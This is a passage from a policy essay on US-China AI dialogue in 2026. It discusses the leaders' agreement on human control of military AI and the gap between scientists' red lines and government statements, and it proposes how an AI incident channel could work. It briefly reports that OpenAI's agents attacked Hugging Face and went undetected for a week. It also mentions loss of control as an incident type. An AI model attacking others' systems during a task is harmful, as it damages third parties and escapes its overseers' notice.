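The White House had said that the next round would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected each side to tell the other which methods work best for testing advanced models before developers release them, and for making sure that people stay in command of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

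United Daily News gave the date of the round as 27 November. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri described the round as upcoming in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Public reports do not establish whether the round took place on the 27th, and neither government is known to have published results from it by early December.

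The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. An air defence gun that automatically fires at an incoming missile would violate the first version but probably not the second.

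China's published account was more cautious. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Diplomats cannot yet hold either government to the agreement. No written statement from the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and more than a week after the meeting neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

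### From the scientists' words to the governments'

Officials have taken up several subjects that the scientists raised first, but usually in weaker language. The source for the first official statement in the table is *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

| Subject | Scientists | Governments |
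|---|---|---|
| Weapons | March 2024: no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | May 2026: Bessent announces a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists |
| Emergencies | September 2024: states should agree on preparedness measures | September 2026: a channel for incidents |
| Testing | July 2025: developers should prove that a system is safe before releasing it | November 2026: Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods |
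| Human control | March 2024: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval | November 2026: Xi wants AI to remain under human control |

The scientists wrote rules for AI systems and their developers, but the governments have mostly agreed to talk to each other, which restricts no company. The mandate on autonomous weapons changed in a similar way when "negotiate" became "elaborate", and the record shows when that happened and who reportedly objected. Nobody has published a comparable record for the American and Chinese texts on AI.

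The private meetings plausibly had some influence, because some participants were close to their governments. Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing statement, was once China's vice foreign minister, and Colin Kahl, who spoke in Dubai, had been a senior Pentagon official. Such people can explain ideas to former colleagues in terms officials use. The timing also fits, since the scientists called for emergency preparedness two years before the channel was announced.

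But governments had other sources for the same ideas. The United States, for example, had already adopted human control of nuclear weapons as policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it did not need scientists to suggest the sentence on nuclear weapons. Track 2 talks may have helped make that sentence acceptable to China, but no public document shows this. The summer's incidents are a simpler explanation for the channel than a statement from Venice, because OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company only two months before the announcement. Nobody has yet found an equivalent of Khrushchev's letter for AI, though historians may find one when the archives open, perhaps decades from now.

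### What an incident channel needs

The channel that Trump and Xi announced has no published opening date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the governments have not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. According to Arab48, the White House text does not name the agencies responsible. Diplomats could settle most of these details without agreeing on anything else about AI.

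The two governments first need to define an incident. The list proposed in the opinion piece published by the GCSP includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, and a significant loss of control. It would be reasonable to call a foreign government about any of these. The list also includes any behaviour "outside intended limits", which is too broad, because models misbehave in minor ways every day. An officer who receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. The governments could instead limit the channel to incidents that might harm people in the other country or look like an attack by one government on the other.

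The same piece proposes a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, similar to the one in New York's law on frontier AI. That may be enough for a company reporting to its own regulator, but it would be slow for a warning between rival states, since a victim may suspect an attack and retaliate within hours. The deadline also needs a starting point. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, and a deadline counted from discovery would have allowed another three days. A useful channel should therefore accept an early message in which the sender describes what is happening and admits not knowing who is responsible.

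Each government also needs a contact point that is staffed at all hours and can confirm that a message is genuine. A telephone line alone does not guarantee an answer. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI channel would be more reliable if both governments promised in writing to keep it open during disputes about other matters. Either government could still break that promise, but it would have to explain why.

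The person who answers must be able to reach technical staff. If agents running on American servers were attacking a Chinese hospital's computers, a diplomat in Washington could do little without someone who can read the records of the attack and someone at the developer who can stop the agents. Both governments would have to arrange this with their companies beforehand, including what the engineers may tell a foreign official. AISI's American and Chinese counterparts would be better suited to this work than the trade officials who lead the dialogue.

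Finally, the staff need to rehearse, as the seismologists in Geneva did before their second worldwide test. They could use an invented incident, which would reveal no secrets about any real model. The exercise would show whether the phone numbers work, whether translators know the technical terms and who has the authority to shut a system down.

The two armed forces already do something like this for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Officers meet regularly to review how well both sides have followed the rules, most recently in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Their defence departments also discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Neither set of talks is about AI, but a yearly review would suit the AI channel because the list of incidents will need to be revised often.

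### Which kinds of cooperation look feasible

Ebner, Jamal and two other students at the Geneva Graduate Institute surveyed and interviewed experts and reviewed existing research for their 2025/26 project, *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*. The experts considered cooperation most feasible in three areas: building capacity, reporting incidents, and agreeing on a shared classification of risks. None of these requires a government to reveal sensitive details or give others access to its computers.

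This is a small student project that concentrates on Latin America, with African countries for comparison, so it is weak evidence about what Washington and Beijing would accept. But its findings are consistent with what the two governments have done. They chose a channel for incidents before any limit on models, and the experts in Dubai worked on shared terms. The respondents also ranked military uses as the most severe risk overall, so the easiest cooperation may do little about the risk that most concerns them.

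Ebner and colleagues found that, of all the groups in AI governance, experts trusted companies least, mainly because of the profit motive and a lack of openness. They trusted academics and civil society groups most, but thought these had too little power to affect the outcome. The students recommend inviting the engineers who develop models instead of the companies' policy staff. The advice also suits an incident channel, since an engineer can explain what a model did and has less practice in defending the company.

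### How late the channel is

The May 2023 statement on extinction, which both Chinese and American scientists signed, can again serve as the first warning. The date of need is still April 2026.

| Measure | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | May 2023 to April 2026 | 2 years 11 months |
| Start delay | May 2023 to May 2024 | 1 year |
| Preparation time by December 2026 | From May 2024 | At least 2 years 7 months, with no sign yet that the channel is working |

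The channel is at least eight months late. Counting the Beijing red lines of March 2024 as the warning would cut the delay in starting to two months, but the channel would be just as late. Most of the lost time came after the Geneva meeting, when the governments went more than two years without another round of talks on AI. Private experts kept meeting during that gap, so they could have had a draft definition of an incident ready when officials returned. If they wrote one, it has not appeared in the official announcements.

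### Secrets, delay and the guest list

The most serious objection to these talks is that they could leak dangerous or valuable knowledge. A scientist who explains how to test a model for hacking ability may also be explaining how to bring that ability out. Pugwash participants could discuss how to detect an explosion without describing how to build a bomb, but testing for an AI capability is often harder to separate from producing it. American companies also risk revealing commercial secrets to their Chinese competitors. Experts can reduce these risks by keeping to definitions, reporting procedures and invented scenarios, as the participants in Dubai largely did. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposes would need much stricter limits. The two sides could begin with tests of whether a model obeys an order to stop, which are less useful to an attacker than tests of hacking ability.

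Another worry is that governments use talks to look responsible while they continue to race. The evidence from 2026 partly supports this. In September, Trump agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November, Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, but he offered no way of checking it. China benefits from appearing as an equal of the United States in any formal dialogue between the two. Still, a channel can work even if governments open it for selfish reasons. Their intentions would be easier to judge if they published an opening date and held a joint exercise, neither of which would slow down an AI developer. If they have done neither by the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that the talks are more than public relations.

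Finally, the scientists in these meetings are not representative of their field. Those who accept an invitation to discuss AI safety are more likely than their colleagues to think that AI is dangerous, and the organisers choose whom to invite. A joint statement therefore shows that some leading Chinese and American scientists agree, but not that most researchers do. Such a statement is still valuable when politicians claim that the other side does not care about safety. Chinese participants may also be less free than American ones to disagree with their government, as Soviet scientists were at Pugwash.

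Organisers could invite a few respected sceptics and publish their objections with the statement. Unanimous statements would become rarer, but officials could be more confident that those statements would survive criticism at home. Inviting sceptics would not help the many countries left out of both the private and the official talks. If American and Chinese officials agree on a definition of an AI incident, they could offer it to the Global Dialogue in May 2027, so that the Kenyan or Brazilian government could use the same form to report an attack.
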